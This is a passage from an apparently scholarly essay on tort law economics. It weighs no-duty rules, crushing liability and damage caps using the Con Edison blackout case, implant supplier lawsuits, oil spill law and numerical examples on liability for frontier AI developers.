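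Meyer wanted liability both to spread losses and to encourage safety, and here the two aims conflict. If the regulator lets Con Edison recover every dollar from customers who can't switch suppliers, the company has little financial reason to prevent the next blackout. If the regulator refuses, the company keeps that incentive, but its shareholders bear the loss. The regulator could split the loss, for example by making shareholders pay up to some share of a year's profit and customers pay the rest. That would protect the company from ruin while leaving it a good reason to train its system operators.

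### Losing the company and losing the electricity

If the claims had exceeded everything Con Edison owned, the shareholders would have lost their investment and the victims would have received much of its value. Like any other payment of damages, that is a transfer and not a social loss in itself. Shareholders can also protect themselves by owning many companies, but victims have no similar way to spread the risk of an injury such as a broken hip.

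Losing the electricity would be a social loss, but bankruptcy would not have removed the power stations and cables or New Yorkers' demand for power. In a reorganisation, a bankrupt company keeps operating while it settles with its creditors, who may end up owning it. The Californian utility PG&E, for example, went on supplying power while it was bankrupt over wildfire claims. Reorganisation also has costs, since lawyers are expensive, lenders ask for higher interest and managers may put off maintenance. These costs count, but they are usually much smaller than the value of the whole service.

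Con Edison couldn't easily have withdrawn beforehand either, because a New York statute obliged it to supply everyone in its territory who applied. The threat of withdrawal is more credible from a firm that can choose its customers. An accounting firm is also harder to reorganise than a utility, because its staff can leave within weeks and take the clients with them. So the crushing-liability argument seems to fit the accountants in *Ultramares* better than it fits Con Edison. But if the same accountants go to work for a competitor, the public still gets its audits.

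The safeguard example shows how much a firm's failure would have to cost before it outweighed the duty's net gain of $30 million a year. Suppose that every disaster that still happens bankrupts the developer, and that the bankruptcy costs society C on top of the original harm. The expected cost of bankruptcy is then 0.002 × C a year, which exceeds $30 million only if C is more than $15 billion. (This assumes that the prospect of bankruptcy doesn't weaken the developer's reason to buy the safeguard, which it might.)

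If a service worth $2 billion a year stopped for six months, and reorganising the firm cost another $500 million, C would be $1.5 billion. That adds only $3 million a year to the expected cost of the duty. If the same service ended permanently, its lost value would be $40 billion at a discount rate of 5%, which adds $80 million a year and reverses the result. The argument therefore depends on whether someone would keep the service running after the firm's owners had lost their money.

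### Who should have to prove that liability is crushing?

Meyer would have made Con Edison prove to a judge, before trial, that liability would be ruinous. Judges already decide other preliminary facts this way, such as whether a witness is competent to testify. He also borrowed a list of considerations from *Tarasoff*, a California case on the duties of psychotherapists. A court could have used the list to decide what evidence to request, since it includes the burden on the defendant, the consequences for the community, and the availability and cost of insurance.

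The best reason for putting the burden on the defendant is that it has the information. When the Congressional Research Service asked Con Edison for the total of the claims and lawsuits against it, the company didn't provide it. The researchers had to estimate its blackout costs from newspapers and called the company uncooperative, though Corwin and Miles thanked it for its help in the same year. In the *Koch* litigation, where a large figure helped its case, the company did give one, which Quimbee reports as $200 million. An injured tenant can't check such a figure without access to the company's records.

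There are reasonable objections to such a hearing. It would add back some of the legal costs that a no-duty rule is supposed to save. If the outcome depended on one defendant's finances, a rich company would owe a duty that a poor one did not, and companies might keep their assets low to avoid the duty. Kaye also wanted a rule that would apply beyond a single incident. Meyer had partly anticipated this by preferring a general forecast of what future blackouts might cost. He would have looked back at the 1977 claims only if nobody could make that forecast. A court could hold that inquiry once for a whole type of defendant, and a regulated utility's public filings would already contain much of the evidence.

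The evidence will often be inconclusive, since nobody can forecast the claims from a disaster that hasn't happened. When it is, it makes sense for the defendant to lose, because a duty of care is the ordinary starting point for physical harm. To avoid the duty, a company like Con Edison would have to show that the additional claims, after insurance and whatever it could recover through rates, would probably deprive the public of service for long enough to outweigh the benefit of the precautions that the duty would encourage.

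## The argument that a no-duty rule encourages useful activity

Liability can harm the public even if nobody goes bankrupt. A firm that expects to pay for accidents may serve fewer customers or stay out of a risky line of business, which hurts people who would have benefited from its work without paying for it. Another defence of no-duty rules is therefore that some activities benefit outsiders so much that the law should encourage them, and can do so by excusing the people who carry them on from a duty of care.

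### Taxis, lions and zoos

The argument builds on the difference between levels of care and levels of activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) illustrates this with taxi drivers, who will hit some pedestrians however carefully they drive. Under negligence, a careful driver's fares don't have to cover those injuries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ride costs $20 to provide and causes $2 of expected injury to pedestrians. A passenger who values the ride at $21 takes it, and society is $1 worse off. Under strict liability, drivers take the same care but add the $2 to the fare, so that passenger doesn't take the ride.

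Shavell also proves that if pedestrians can affect the number of accidents too, no liability rule based on care and harm gets everyone's behaviour right, because drivers and pedestrians would each have to bear the whole loss to drive or walk the right amount. Strict liability is then the better choice only if reducing driving matters more than reducing walking.

He also looks at sellers who face no liability. Restaurants would still guard against food poisoning if diners knew how risky each restaurant was, because diners would avoid the bad ones. If diners know only the average risk, a clean restaurant can't charge more, so restaurants take less care. A pedestrian has even less influence over how safely a taxi carrying someone else is driven.

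Hylton (2006), in *Duty in Tort Law*, objects that this account would extend strict liability to ordinary driving and almost everything else, because care never prevents every accident and the account treats the remaining accidents as sufficient reason for strict liability. He thinks the account omits external benefits, which are gains to people who don't pay for them, such as a colleague who gets an occasional lift to work. These have to be weighed against external costs, which are harms to people who aren't compensated for them. Hylton then matches four legal rules to the balance between the two.

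| Rule | Effect on the activity | When Hylton favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Stops it | External costs are so high that no amount of the activity is worthwhile |
| Strict liability | Taxes it | External costs are well above external benefits |
| Negligence | Leaves its scale alone | The two are roughly equal |
| No duty | Subsidises it | External benefits are far above external costs |

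Someone who keeps a lion in the backyard puts the neighbours at risk and gives them little in return, so the law makes the owner strictly liable. Some courts have applied negligence to zoos instead, which Hylton attributes to the benefits zoos offer the public.

Unlike an ordinary subsidy, the no-duty rule can save a careful firm only the cost of its precautions, because such a firm already owes no damages under negligence. Hylton says this explicitly, but in his diagram the firm's own costs fall while the harm from each unit of activity stays the same. If the firm saves money by dropping its precautions, that harm should rise.

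### What the subsidy costs

Suppose a firm makes q units of something. The first is worth almost $100 to its buyer and each additional one is worth $1 less, so the last is worth $(100 − q). Each unit costs $20 to produce. Taking care adds $10 to the cost of each unit and cuts its expected harm to strangers from $25 to $5. Each unit also brings $15 of benefit to people who don't pay for it. Competition leads firms to expand until the last unit is worth only what it costs to make.

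Under negligence, the firm takes care, its costs are $30 per unit, and it stops at 70 units. This is slightly below the ideal of 80 units, where 100 − q + 15 = 20 + 10 + 5. That equation includes the outside benefit of $15 and the remaining harm of $5. When the firm takes care, total benefits minus total costs are 80q − q²/2, or $3,150 at 70 units and $3,200 at 80.

Under a no-duty rule, the firm drops the precaution, its cost per unit falls to $20, and it makes exactly 80 units. But each unit carries $25 of expected harm, so the net benefit is only $2,400. The ten extra units would have added $50 if the firm had made them carefully, but dropping care loses $10 on each of the 80 units, or $800.

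The result can go the other way. Raise the outside benefit to $40 a unit, and suppose that expected harm without care is only $16, so that $10 of care prevents $11 of harm. Negligence still gives 70 units, now worth $4,900 in total, and no duty gives 80 units worth $5,120. More generally, let E be the outside benefit per unit and k the harm that care prevents per unit minus what care costs. With these demand and cost figures, no duty beats negligence only if

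80k < 10(E − 10).

The left side is the loss from carelessness on all 80 units, and the right side is the gain from ten more units. In the first case k is 10, so the outside benefit would have to exceed $90 a unit, eighteen times the harm that remains after care. In the second case k is only 1. A very large outside benefit therefore doesn't justify the subsidy unless care also does little good.

The subsidy from a no-duty rule is also arbitrary in size. The firm saves the cost of precautions, which has no particular connection with how much it benefits outsiders. No duty led to the ideal 80 units in the first case only because the cost of care happened to equal the outside benefit minus the remaining harm. A payment of $10 a unit alongside negligence would also have produced 80 units, but with care, for a net benefit of $3,200 in the first case and $5,200 in the second. The case for no duty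 therefore depends on nobody making such a payment.

The harm in these sums is expected harm. The $5 could be a one-in-ten chance of $50 in damage or a one-in-four-billion chance of a $20 billion disaster. The comparison comes out the same either way, apart from the problems of insurance and ruin that very large losses bring. A judge who refuses to impose a duty because a blackout caused so much damage is relying on total harm, which plays no part in the argument for a subsidy. If anything, a larger disaster at the same odds means higher expected harm, and so more harm for care to prevent.

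If the safeguard in the example costs $30 million a year however many people use the model, it doesn't make an extra user more expensive to serve. Removing the duty would then save the developer money without giving it a reason to expand, unless it was about to close. If the cost instead rises with use and the developer spends $10 billion a year, dropping the safeguard would cut its costs by 0.3%. If activity grew by the same percentage, that would be $30 million of extra development. The developer would find this only just worthwhile, so almost all of the social gain would have to go to outsiders. To outweigh society's net loss of $30 million a year from dropping the safeguard, each extra dollar of development would have to bring outsiders more than about a dollar of benefit. A technology with so many uses could bring benefits that large, but this would need evidence.

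### Rescuers, railways and power companies

Hylton's best examples of the subsidy are cases where little care is at stake, and none resembles the case of a company whose mistakes injure strangers. In *Eckert*, a New York case from 1871, a man threw a child clear of a train and was killed by it. The court refused to treat a rescuer as careless about his own safety unless he had been rash or reckless. Hylton reads this as a subsidy for rescue, which seems fair. But a careless rescuer gets hurt himself, so he has a strong reason to be careful whatever the legal rule. Football players likewise owe their opponents no ordinary duty of care, and lawyers owe none to the other side. In both cases the public wants the aggression that a duty would discourage.

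Hylton's railway case comes closer. Two men beat up a passenger in Cleveland and left him with his leg across a rail, where a train hit him. The Ohio court classed him as a trespasser and held that the transit authority had no duty to look out for him. Hylton defends the ruling partly on the ground that such a duty would make rail travel exorbitantly expensive. However, if watching every yard of track would cost more than the injuries it prevented, the railway isn't negligent under the Hand test and should win without a no-duty rule. The rule helps if juries would often misapply the test, or if defending a suit is expensive even when the railway wins.

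Con Edison fits the argument poorly. Most of the benefit of electricity goes to customers who pay for it, so it doesn't count as external. Electricity does have some external benefits, such as lit streets and working traffic signals. But because the company couldn't turn customers away, liability to people like Julius Strauss was unlikely to reduce the amount of electricity it sold. The ruling therefore subsidized a service that Con Edison already had to provide.

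### The suppliers who stopped selling to implant makers

There is good evidence that liability can drive useful firms out of a market. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw joint implants, filed for bankruptcy in June 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, which had earned DuPont a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

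In January 1993 DuPont wrote to customers that it would phase out sales to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo reprint the letter in the online appendix to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* Other suppliers had seen what happened to DuPont, and many had also faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as their main reason.

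Galasso and Luo (2022) studied how the loss of suppliers affected the development of new implants. They compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990, excluding jaw and breast implants. The remaining implant makers had mostly lost their suppliers because of other companies' faulty products. In their 2019 draft, which covers about 46,600 patents applied for from 1985 to 1995, they found that implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. Patenting by American firms fell further than patenting by foreign firms, which had easier access to suppliers abroad. Patients might also have lost confidence in implants, but that wouldn't easily explain this difference, because it would have hurt foreign firms selling in America too.

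The suppliers' own polymer research did not decline significantly, because implants were a tiny part of their business. That also helps explain why they left the implant market so readily. Their exit hurt implant makers and future patients. Galasso and Luo roughly estimate the loss from missing devices of four types at $11.9 billion a year, or $4.1 billion if far fewer hospitals would have used them. Neither figure subtracts the injuries that some of those devices would have caused.

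Congress responded in 1998 by exempting material suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, though the paper presents this as illustrative. The exemption works much like a no-duty rule, and a sensible one. DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer, so in the numerical case's terms its k was close to zero. Excusing the implant makers would have been quite different, because they could do a lot to make implants safer, and they remained liable. DuPont left the market because of the cost of successfully defending lawsuits, so a quick way to dismiss weak claims might have kept it there.

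Lawsuits against the device makers themselves seem to have had milder effects. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. Large groups of lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and while one was active, the firms being sued were about 40% less likely to apply to introduce a new product in the same category. The decline didn't spread to other categories and ended soon after the litigation did, and patenting was unaffected. Devices that firms introduced during or after the litigation were also safer than earlier ones, so some of the missing products may have been worth delaying.

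The wider evidence is also mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, notes that more liability can raise or lower innovation and sometimes has little or no effect on product safety. Galasso and Luo review two large studies, one of them their own, in which more liability was associated with more research or patenting on average, possibly because firms were developing safer designs. The implant suppliers may be an extreme case, since they had almost nothing to gain by staying.

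Galasso and Luo suggest that something similar could happen in AI, where small start-ups may depend on a few large suppliers and go bankrupt when claims exceed their value. A frontier developer that sells a medical start-up access to its model is a little like DuPont. But the developer can test how the model answers medical questions, change those answers and cut off a careless customer, so it has far more influence over the finished product than a polymer supplier does.

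### Is releasing a dangerous model careless?

Scholars of AI liability mostly argue about whether to go beyond negligence to strict liability. The dispute matters for no-duty rules because it also depends on how much harm care can't prevent and how much benefit developers can't charge for. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and compares the risk to that of activities the law already treats as abnormally dangerous.

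The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has made the activity-level argument for this approach. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that if he runs someone over in his SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts to treat AI in the same way, asking whether a developer carried out the usual tests and safety training, but probably not whether it should have trained or deployed a model that it didn't understand. In a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan quotes, he adds that negligence "has no purchase" on harmful behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent, because there is no reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take.

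The table shows what would be gained or lost if he is right. The first two rows repeat the cases above and add strict liability. In the third row, care is still worth its $10 cost, but it reduces expected harm only from $80 a unit to $60. All figures are per unit except the net benefits, which are totals.

| Outside benefit | Harm with care | Harm without care | Net benefit, strict liability | Net benefit, negligence | Net benefit, no duty |
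|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $5 | $25 | $3,088 | $3,150 | $2,400 |
| $40 | $5 | $16 | $4,713 | $4,900 | $5,120 |
| $15 | $60 | $80 | $200 | −$700 | −$2,000 |

When care prevents most of the harm, it makes little difference whether the firm also pays for the rest. When care prevents less of it, a careful firm under negligence still makes 70 units and does more harm than good, while under strict liability it makes only the ten most valuable units.

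Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks Weil has the law wrong. He argues that releasing a model despite a serious risk that nobody knows how to reduce can be described as too much of an activity, but equally as a failure to take care in developing and releasing models. He relies on the legal scholar Stephen Gilles, who argued in 1992 that many risky decisions fit either description. For example, taking the scenic route can be seen as a decision to drive more miles or as a careless choice of route. If the line between care and activity depends on how someone words the complaint, a court can't use it to decide which decisions are beyond its reach.

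Courts have held that carrying on an activity at all can be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone*, which concerned a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play it there at all. Ramakrishnan accepts that few judges would let a jury decide whether a driver's scenic detour was worthwhile. He attributes this to social norms, which tolerate the ordinary risks of driving but not the release of a model that might do serious harm in ways its maker can't predict. In the cases he found of harmful model behaviour, developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, and none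 argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

This is a good answer to the claim that negligence can't apply to the decision to release, but it addresses the economic problem less completely. In the third row, a court that treated full release as careless would keep the firm out of the market and avoid the $700 loss. To do better than strict liability, the court would have to determine that a limited release was reasonable and roughly how limited it should be. That may sometimes be practical, since developers already give some powerful models to selected users first. But the court would need to estimate the benefits and risks of each option, while strict liability leaves that to the developer, which knows more. And whenever the court finds a release reasonable, the developer pays nothing for the harm that remains.

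Weil responds to the worry about lost innovation by arguing that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to cover the damages. That holds only if they receive most of the benefits. Ramakrishnan argues that a general-purpose technology is especially likely to benefit people who don't pay for it, so a developer that bears all the costs but collects only some of the benefits will do too little. This is Hylton's reason for preferring negligence when outside benefits are substantial. (Ramakrishnan's separate argument for negligence concerns developers unable to pay.) Neither he nor Weil quantifies the outside benefits.

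The obvious compromise is strict liability plus a subsidy, which Shavell defended in 2018 and Weil also supports. In the first row of the table, strict liability with a payment of $15 a unit would give the ideal result. Ramakrishnan objects that a developer makes many small decisions about what its model will do, such as whether it will answer a question about the safe dose of a common medicine or write code that has both harmless and malicious uses. Even with a general grant, answering would expose the developer to liability and refusing wouldn't. The subsidy would have to reward particular useful answers, and no government is likely to manage that soon.

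The objection is strong, but it also applies to a broad no-duty rule. Excusing developers from any duty of care would encourage both harmless coding lessons and help with computer worms, and it would save the most money for developers whose models need the most expensive safeguards.

Ramakrishnan rejects the view that developers should owe no duty at all over misuse of their models, but he accepts narrower no-duty rulings. His examples include cases where a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into databases, or makes e-mail so efficient that a criminal can send more malware. Courts have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid driving licences, and he thinks judges may need to dismiss many comparable claims against developers early.

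However, his argument about release could backfire. He cites a comment in the Restatement (Third) under which a claim that merely making a product was careless gives a court reason to consider a no-duty rule. A lawyer who argues that a developer should never have released its model may therefore prompt the judge to ask whether the developer owed a duty at all. The numerical case suggests that the answer should depend on what the developer could have detected. If it can't distinguish the criminal's e-mails from everyone else's, a duty would mostly discourage e-mail. But if it could have found the dangerous capability in testing and held the model back, a no-duty rule would remove the incentive to take the care that mattered most.

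## The objection that no-duty rules shield the largest harms

Critics object that no-duty rules remove the incentive to take care where care is most valuable. A firm that pays the full cost of small accidents but only a twentieth of the cost of very large ones will spend too little on preventing the large ones.

How serious this problem is depends on where the court sets the limit on who can sue. In the table, customers always suffer 5% of the harm. In the last column, the court lets everyone sue until the total harm reaches $10 billion, and only customers after that.

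| Total harm | Owed if everyone can sue | Owed if only customers can sue | Owed with a $10 billion threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | $10 million | $200 million |
| $2 billion | $2 billion | $100 million | $2 billion |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

If only customers can sue, whatever the size of the accident, the firm pays too little for every accident but still pays more for a bigger one. With the $10 billion threshold, it pays half as much for a $20 billion disaster as for a $2 billion one. The threshold also gives the firm an incentive to let an accident get worse once it is under way, because the firm owes $9 billion for $9 billion of harm but only about $500 million if the harm goes just past $10 billion.

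The Strauss ruling comes uncomfortably close to a threshold like that, though no judge would announce one. Kaye framed her holding as a rule for "a blackout of a metropolis of several million residents and visitors". She also cited an older case in which an electric company that had agreed to install ceiling lights owed a duty to its customer's employee. So a person who fell because the lights had failed in a single building might have had a better claim than Strauss. A later decision on the New York Courts website describes the restriction more broadly, as a limit on utilities' duty to non-customers for service interruptions. The size of the blackout doesn't matter on that reading, so the rule is closer to the one in the third column.

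### The safeguard example when the developer can pay

In the example, a $30 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion harm from 0.5% to 0.2%. If a developer owes everyone a duty and could pay any judgment in full, it buys the safeguard to avoid $100 million a year in expected damages.

Now suppose only $1 billion of claims by direct customers survive. The developer's exposure falls to 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million a year, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. Society saves $30 million and suffers $60 million more in expected harm, for a net loss of $30 million a year.

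The surviving claims can prevent this even if they cover only part of the harm. Under negligence, the developer buys the $30 million safeguard once those claims exceed $6 billion, or 30% of the harm, because the safeguard saves it 0.5% of the claims in expected liability. The threshold is that low because a careful developer owes nothing, even for the disasters that the safeguard fails to stop. Under strict liability, it would still pay for those disasters, so the safeguard would save it only 0.3% of the claims, and they would have to exceed $10 billion.

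This partly supports Kaye's remark that limiting recovery to customers hardly makes Con Edison immune from negligence. The company's customers included millions of households and businesses, so their claims may have been a reasonable proxy for everyone's, at least where they could prove gross negligence. Customers' claims are a much worse proxy when a developer's model damages the machines of people who have never used it.

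### Small accidents, large accidents and strangers

The objection is weaker when the same precaution prevents both small and large accidents. In the Food Pageant case, the evidence of Con Edison's carelessness included its staffing decisions and its operator's failure to shed load. Good staffing helps in an ordinary storm as well as in a citywide collapse, so claims from small outages give the company a reason to pay for it. Shedding load, however, causes a small outage to prevent a huge one. A company has a reason to hesitate to do it if it gets complaints about every small outage but pays for little of the damage from a huge one.

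In the safeguard example, the customer claims that survive give the developer a $5 million incentive, so it would buy the safeguard if doing so also saved more than $25 million a year in liability for ordinary accidents. But suppose the $30 million consists of $10 million for routine testing, which prevents ordinary accidents, and $20 million for containment, which matters only in a disaster. The developer may well pay for the testing and skip the containment, and its safety record would still look good until a disaster happened.

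Sometimes the two kinds of harm are inseparable. *The Principle of Misalignment* (Geistfeld 2011) describes a driver who carelessly hits the owner of a small business, whose five employees then lose their jobs. The owner can recover lost profits, but the employees can't recover lost wages. Denying the employees' claims probably does little to make drivers careless, since nobody can endanger their jobs in this way without also endangering their employer.

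The objection is stronger when a firm can choose whom to put at risk. Suppose a company can run a pipeline past its own customers, with expected harm of $10 million a year, or past strangers, with expected harm of $40 million. If it owes a duty only to customers, it will choose the route past strangers, and society loses an extra $30 million a year even if the company maintains the pipeline perfectly.

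Ordinary damages already create a milder version of this problem, because they depend on how much income the victim loses. In *Misalignments in Tort Law*, Porat (2011) argues that courts should count the same risks when they set the standard of care and when they award damages. Taken literally, this would require drivers to take more care in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones, though he found no court that had suggested it. Geistfeld replies that the duty of care protects everyone's safety equally, while damages only measure what each victim lost.

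A firm may also have reasons to take care that don't depend on liability. Regulators can require precautions, and accidents cost the firm money directly. But lost sales alone gave Con Edison little reason to prevent the 1977 blackout, which lasted 25 hours. The company's revenue that year averaged roughly $8.5 million per 25 hours, under 3% of the $350 million lower bound for the blackout's total cost.

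Reputation can matter more. If a disaster would cost the developer $10 billion in lost business, avoiding that loss would justify the safeguard even without liability, since 0.3% of $10 billion is $30 million. A company worth several hundred billion dollars could plausibly lose that much if its customers care about harm to strangers and can tell who caused it. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, was more doubtful about oil companies. It concluded that if a capped insurance pool largely replaced lawsuits over spills, bad press and cleanup costs probably wouldn't lead firms to invest enough in safety, and it cited the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico as evidence. That spill shows that these incentives sometimes fail when the stakes are enormous, though not how many other spills they had prevented.

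### Limiting the duty or limiting the damages

The calculations so far have assumed that a court would still find the developer careless for going without the safeguard. Geistfeld explains that it might not, because the scope of the duty determines which harms count when a court decides how much care is reasonable. If the developer owes a duty only to customers, the safeguard reduces the relevant expected harm by 0.3% of $1 billion, or $3 million a year. That is far less than the safeguard costs, so the developer isn't negligent under the Hand test, and even customers' negligence claims would fail.

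This makes the proxy harder to rely on. Surviving claims of $6 billion would be enough to make the developer buy the safeguard if a court would otherwise find it negligent. But the court would find negligence only if the duty covered more than $10 billion of the harm.

Juries may be less literal. Geistfeld notes that at most five American jurisdictions instruct juries in a way consistent with a cost-benefit test, while most ask what a reasonably careful person would do. The jury that found Con Edison grossly negligent presumably didn't leave out people who had no contract with the company. Still, Geistfeld thinks courts have set the standard of care in a "fundamentally inefficient" way by excluding most financial losses and emotional distress that don't follow from a physical injury to the claimant.

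In his view, Judge Andrews's dissent in *Palsgraf*, a 1928 New York case, offered the more efficient approach. The majority limited a railway's duty to people it could have foreseen injuring. Andrews wrote that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to endanger others unreasonably. Courts could still cut off some claims for damages by requiring proximate cause, which excludes harms too loosely connected with the careless act. Under this approach, a court counts all the harm when deciding how much care to demand, but can still refuse claims that would cost too much to handle.

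Lower damages would normally reduce the incentive to take care. Geistfeld would therefore back the duty with punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish, and with prosecution for criminal negligence. More broadly, he separates the duty from the damages because money can't make up for a death.

American damages for death are low. Geistfeld reports that jury awards in New York City between 1984 and 1993 averaged over $1 million for a death, over $3 million for brain damage and over $500,000 for a herniated disc. Relatives can recover for some of their own losses, but in most states nobody recovers for what the dead person lost by dying. If a firm could satisfy the law by paying damages instead of taking care, killing people would often be cheaper than injuring them.

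Geistfeld therefore argues that the obligation to take care exists before any harm happens, and that a firm has no right to pay compensation instead of meeting it. Courts usually enforce this obligation by requiring reasonable care rather than by banning risky activities in advance, since a right to be free of all risk would put an end to driving. They reserve punishment for people who deliberately or recklessly refuse to take reasonable care. In 1981, for example, a California court upheld punitive damages against Ford, which had concluded that paying compensation would be cheaper than fixing a defective car design.

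In the version of the safeguard example with 2,000 deaths, each death is counted at $10 million. If courts award only $2 million per death, the total is $4 billion, and the expected damages are $20 million a year. The developer would then skip the $30 million safeguard even though it owed a duty to every victim. Only the threat of more than $2 billion in punitive damages would change that. A no-duty rule removes this threat too, because punitive damages in negligence depend on the breach of a duty.

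Punitive damages do little about honest mistakes, and Geistfeld doesn't think people deserve punishment for momentary inattention. Punitive damages are much better suited to a developer that works out the cost of a safeguard and knowingly rejects it than to an operator who misreads a dial.

Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, would let people sue over the creation of a foreseeable, unreasonable risk before an accident happens. They discuss Buckley, a worker whose employer admitted negligently exposing him to asbestos. He had no symptoms, so his claims for emotional distress and the cost of medical monitoring failed, and he could not have obtained an order to stop the exposure either. Their proposal is attractive for disasters that might happen only once, because a court could act before the harm occurred. But everyone at risk could sue, so judges who already worry about a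 flood of lawsuits are unlikely to welcome it.

### Rules that keep some of the incentive

Courts and legislatures have several ways to limit liability without abolishing it. The table applies them to the safeguard example, assuming the harm includes $8 billion of physical injury. The developer buys the safeguard if its expected liability would otherwise be more than $30 million a year.

| Rule | Payment after a disaster | Expected yearly liability without the safeguard | Safeguard bought? |
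|---|---|---|---|
| Full damages for negligence | $20 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| Damages capped at $8 billion | $8 billion | $40 million | Yes |
| Damages capped at $75 million | $75 million | $375,000 | No |
| Gross negligence only, which courts find in a quarter of cases | $20 billion or nothing | $25 million | No |
| Duty limited to physical injury | Nothing, because the developer isn't negligent | Nothing | No |
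| Full harm payable to the state | $20 billion | $100 million | Yes |

The rows for the $8 billion cap and for physical injury illustrate Geistfeld's point. If the duty covers only physical injury, the safeguard prevents $24 million of covered harm a year (0.3% of $8 billion), which is less than it costs. If the duty covers all harm but the court limits damages to physical injury, the result is the same as with the $8 billion cap, and the developer buys the safeguard. Physical injury is a convenient boundary for either the duty or the damages, but it offers no deterrence against a disaster that causes only financial loss.

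A gross negligence rule, like the one in Con Edison's rate schedule, protects a firm from paying for ordinary slips that no amount of spending can eliminate. But a firm may be able to avoid liability by doing very little. In the example, the developer buys the safeguard only if it expects courts to find gross negligence more than 30% of the time. New York may also have kept some liability to strangers for even worse conduct. An earlier ruling about a water company left open what remedy there would be for "reckless and wanton indifference", and Kaye held only that Con Edison's behaviour had not been that bad.

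The Oil Pollution Act capped a company's damages for an offshore spill at $75 million but did not limit its cleanup costs. The cap does not apply if there was gross negligence or a violation of the law. Cohen, in *Deterring Oil Spills*, considers such limits inefficient because they give firms too little reason to prevent spills. Jones (2010), in *Drill Baby . . . Spill Baby*, argues that the cap contributed to the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

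That is hard to establish from one accident. BP, the oil company responsible for the well, set up a $20 billion fund at President Obama's urging, so the cap did not protect it. A company that had foreseen this would have ignored the cap when planning its safety spending. But companies had little reason to foresee it from the statute, and a cap that firms expect to apply does distort their choices. Once damages reach $75 million, only cleanup costs, reputation and the exceptions to the cap give the firm a reason to stop the spill from getting worse.

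In *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) propose replacing the cap with strict liability for all direct losses. More distant economic effects would go uncompensated, which keeps some of the savings of a no-duty rule. Before drilling, a company would have to show that it could cover a disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, perhaps $20 billion. It would also pay the government a tax equal to the expected harm beyond what it could afford.

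They designed the tax for companies with limited assets, but it could also cover harm for which courts deny a duty. If the developer owes $1 billion to customers and nothing to anyone else, $19 billion of harm falls outside the duty. A tax equal to the expected harm would be $95 million a year without the safeguard and $38 million with it, so the developer would save $57 million in tax by spending $30 million on the safeguard. This works only if the government lowers the tax when the developer buys the safeguard. A flat tax of $95 million would discourage development without rewarding care. Officials would also have to estimate in advance the probability of harm with and without the safeguard, and their estimates could be badly wrong.

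A payment to the state after the disaster avoids some of that guesswork and could be much cheaper than individual claims. When the harm consisted of $200 losses to 100 million people, processing their claims cost more than the safeguard was worth, but a single proceeding against the developer would need only a reasonable estimate of the total. However, the victims get nothing unless the state passes the money on, which may be tolerable for a $200 loss but isn't for a broken hip.

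### Hurting more people and owing less

Judge Meyer objected that the Strauss ruling was unfair as well as bad for safety. He called it "particularly perverse" to reduce a company's responsibility because its gross negligence had injured more people. Strauss's injuries were no less severe because other people had also lost power, and he had no control over how many did. Meyer also pointed out that New York had already made manufacturers strictly liable to bystanders injured by defective products, partly because bystanders have no chance to spot the defect and partly because liability would encourage safer products. Both reasons apply fairly well to people on a staircase left dark by a utility.

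Defenders of the ruling reply that any limit on liability leaves someone just outside it. Even Andrews accepted this, giving the example of a careless railway that sets fire to a haystack. If the fire spreads to the haystack owner's house and his neighbour's, the owner can recover for his house but the neighbour can't. Andrews thought people might regret where the line fell, but "drawn somewhere it had to be".

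Golanski (2012), in *A New Look at Duty in Tort Law*, suggests a more principled version of this reply. When judges decide whether a duty exists, they consider how their ruling will affect society and what courts can manage, as well as what people owe each other. On this view, Kaye could deny Strauss's claim without believing that Con Edison had wronged Strauss any less than it had wronged its customers.

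Vague limits also have drawbacks, because people who aren't sure whether a duty applies to them may give up harmless activities to be safe. New Jersey makes a host liable for a drunk guest's accident only if the host knew that the guest was drunk and would be driving. Yet a website quoted in Geistfeld's earlier article on social value advised hosts in states with such liability to consider collecting car keys on arrival, and to hold the party in a licensed restaurant or bar instead of at home.

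These are good reasons to have a clear line, but they don't justify one that excludes more people as the disaster grows. If Con Edison owed a duty to everyone physically injured by a blackout, its liability would still have a limit, and the company would owe more when it hurt more people. Courts can also check whether a new duty leads to the flood of lawsuits they fear. Geistfeld (2024), in *The Equity of Medical Monitoring*, cites a 1965 New Jersey decision that allowed some claims for emotional distress, partly because there was no sign of excessive litigation in other states that allowed them.

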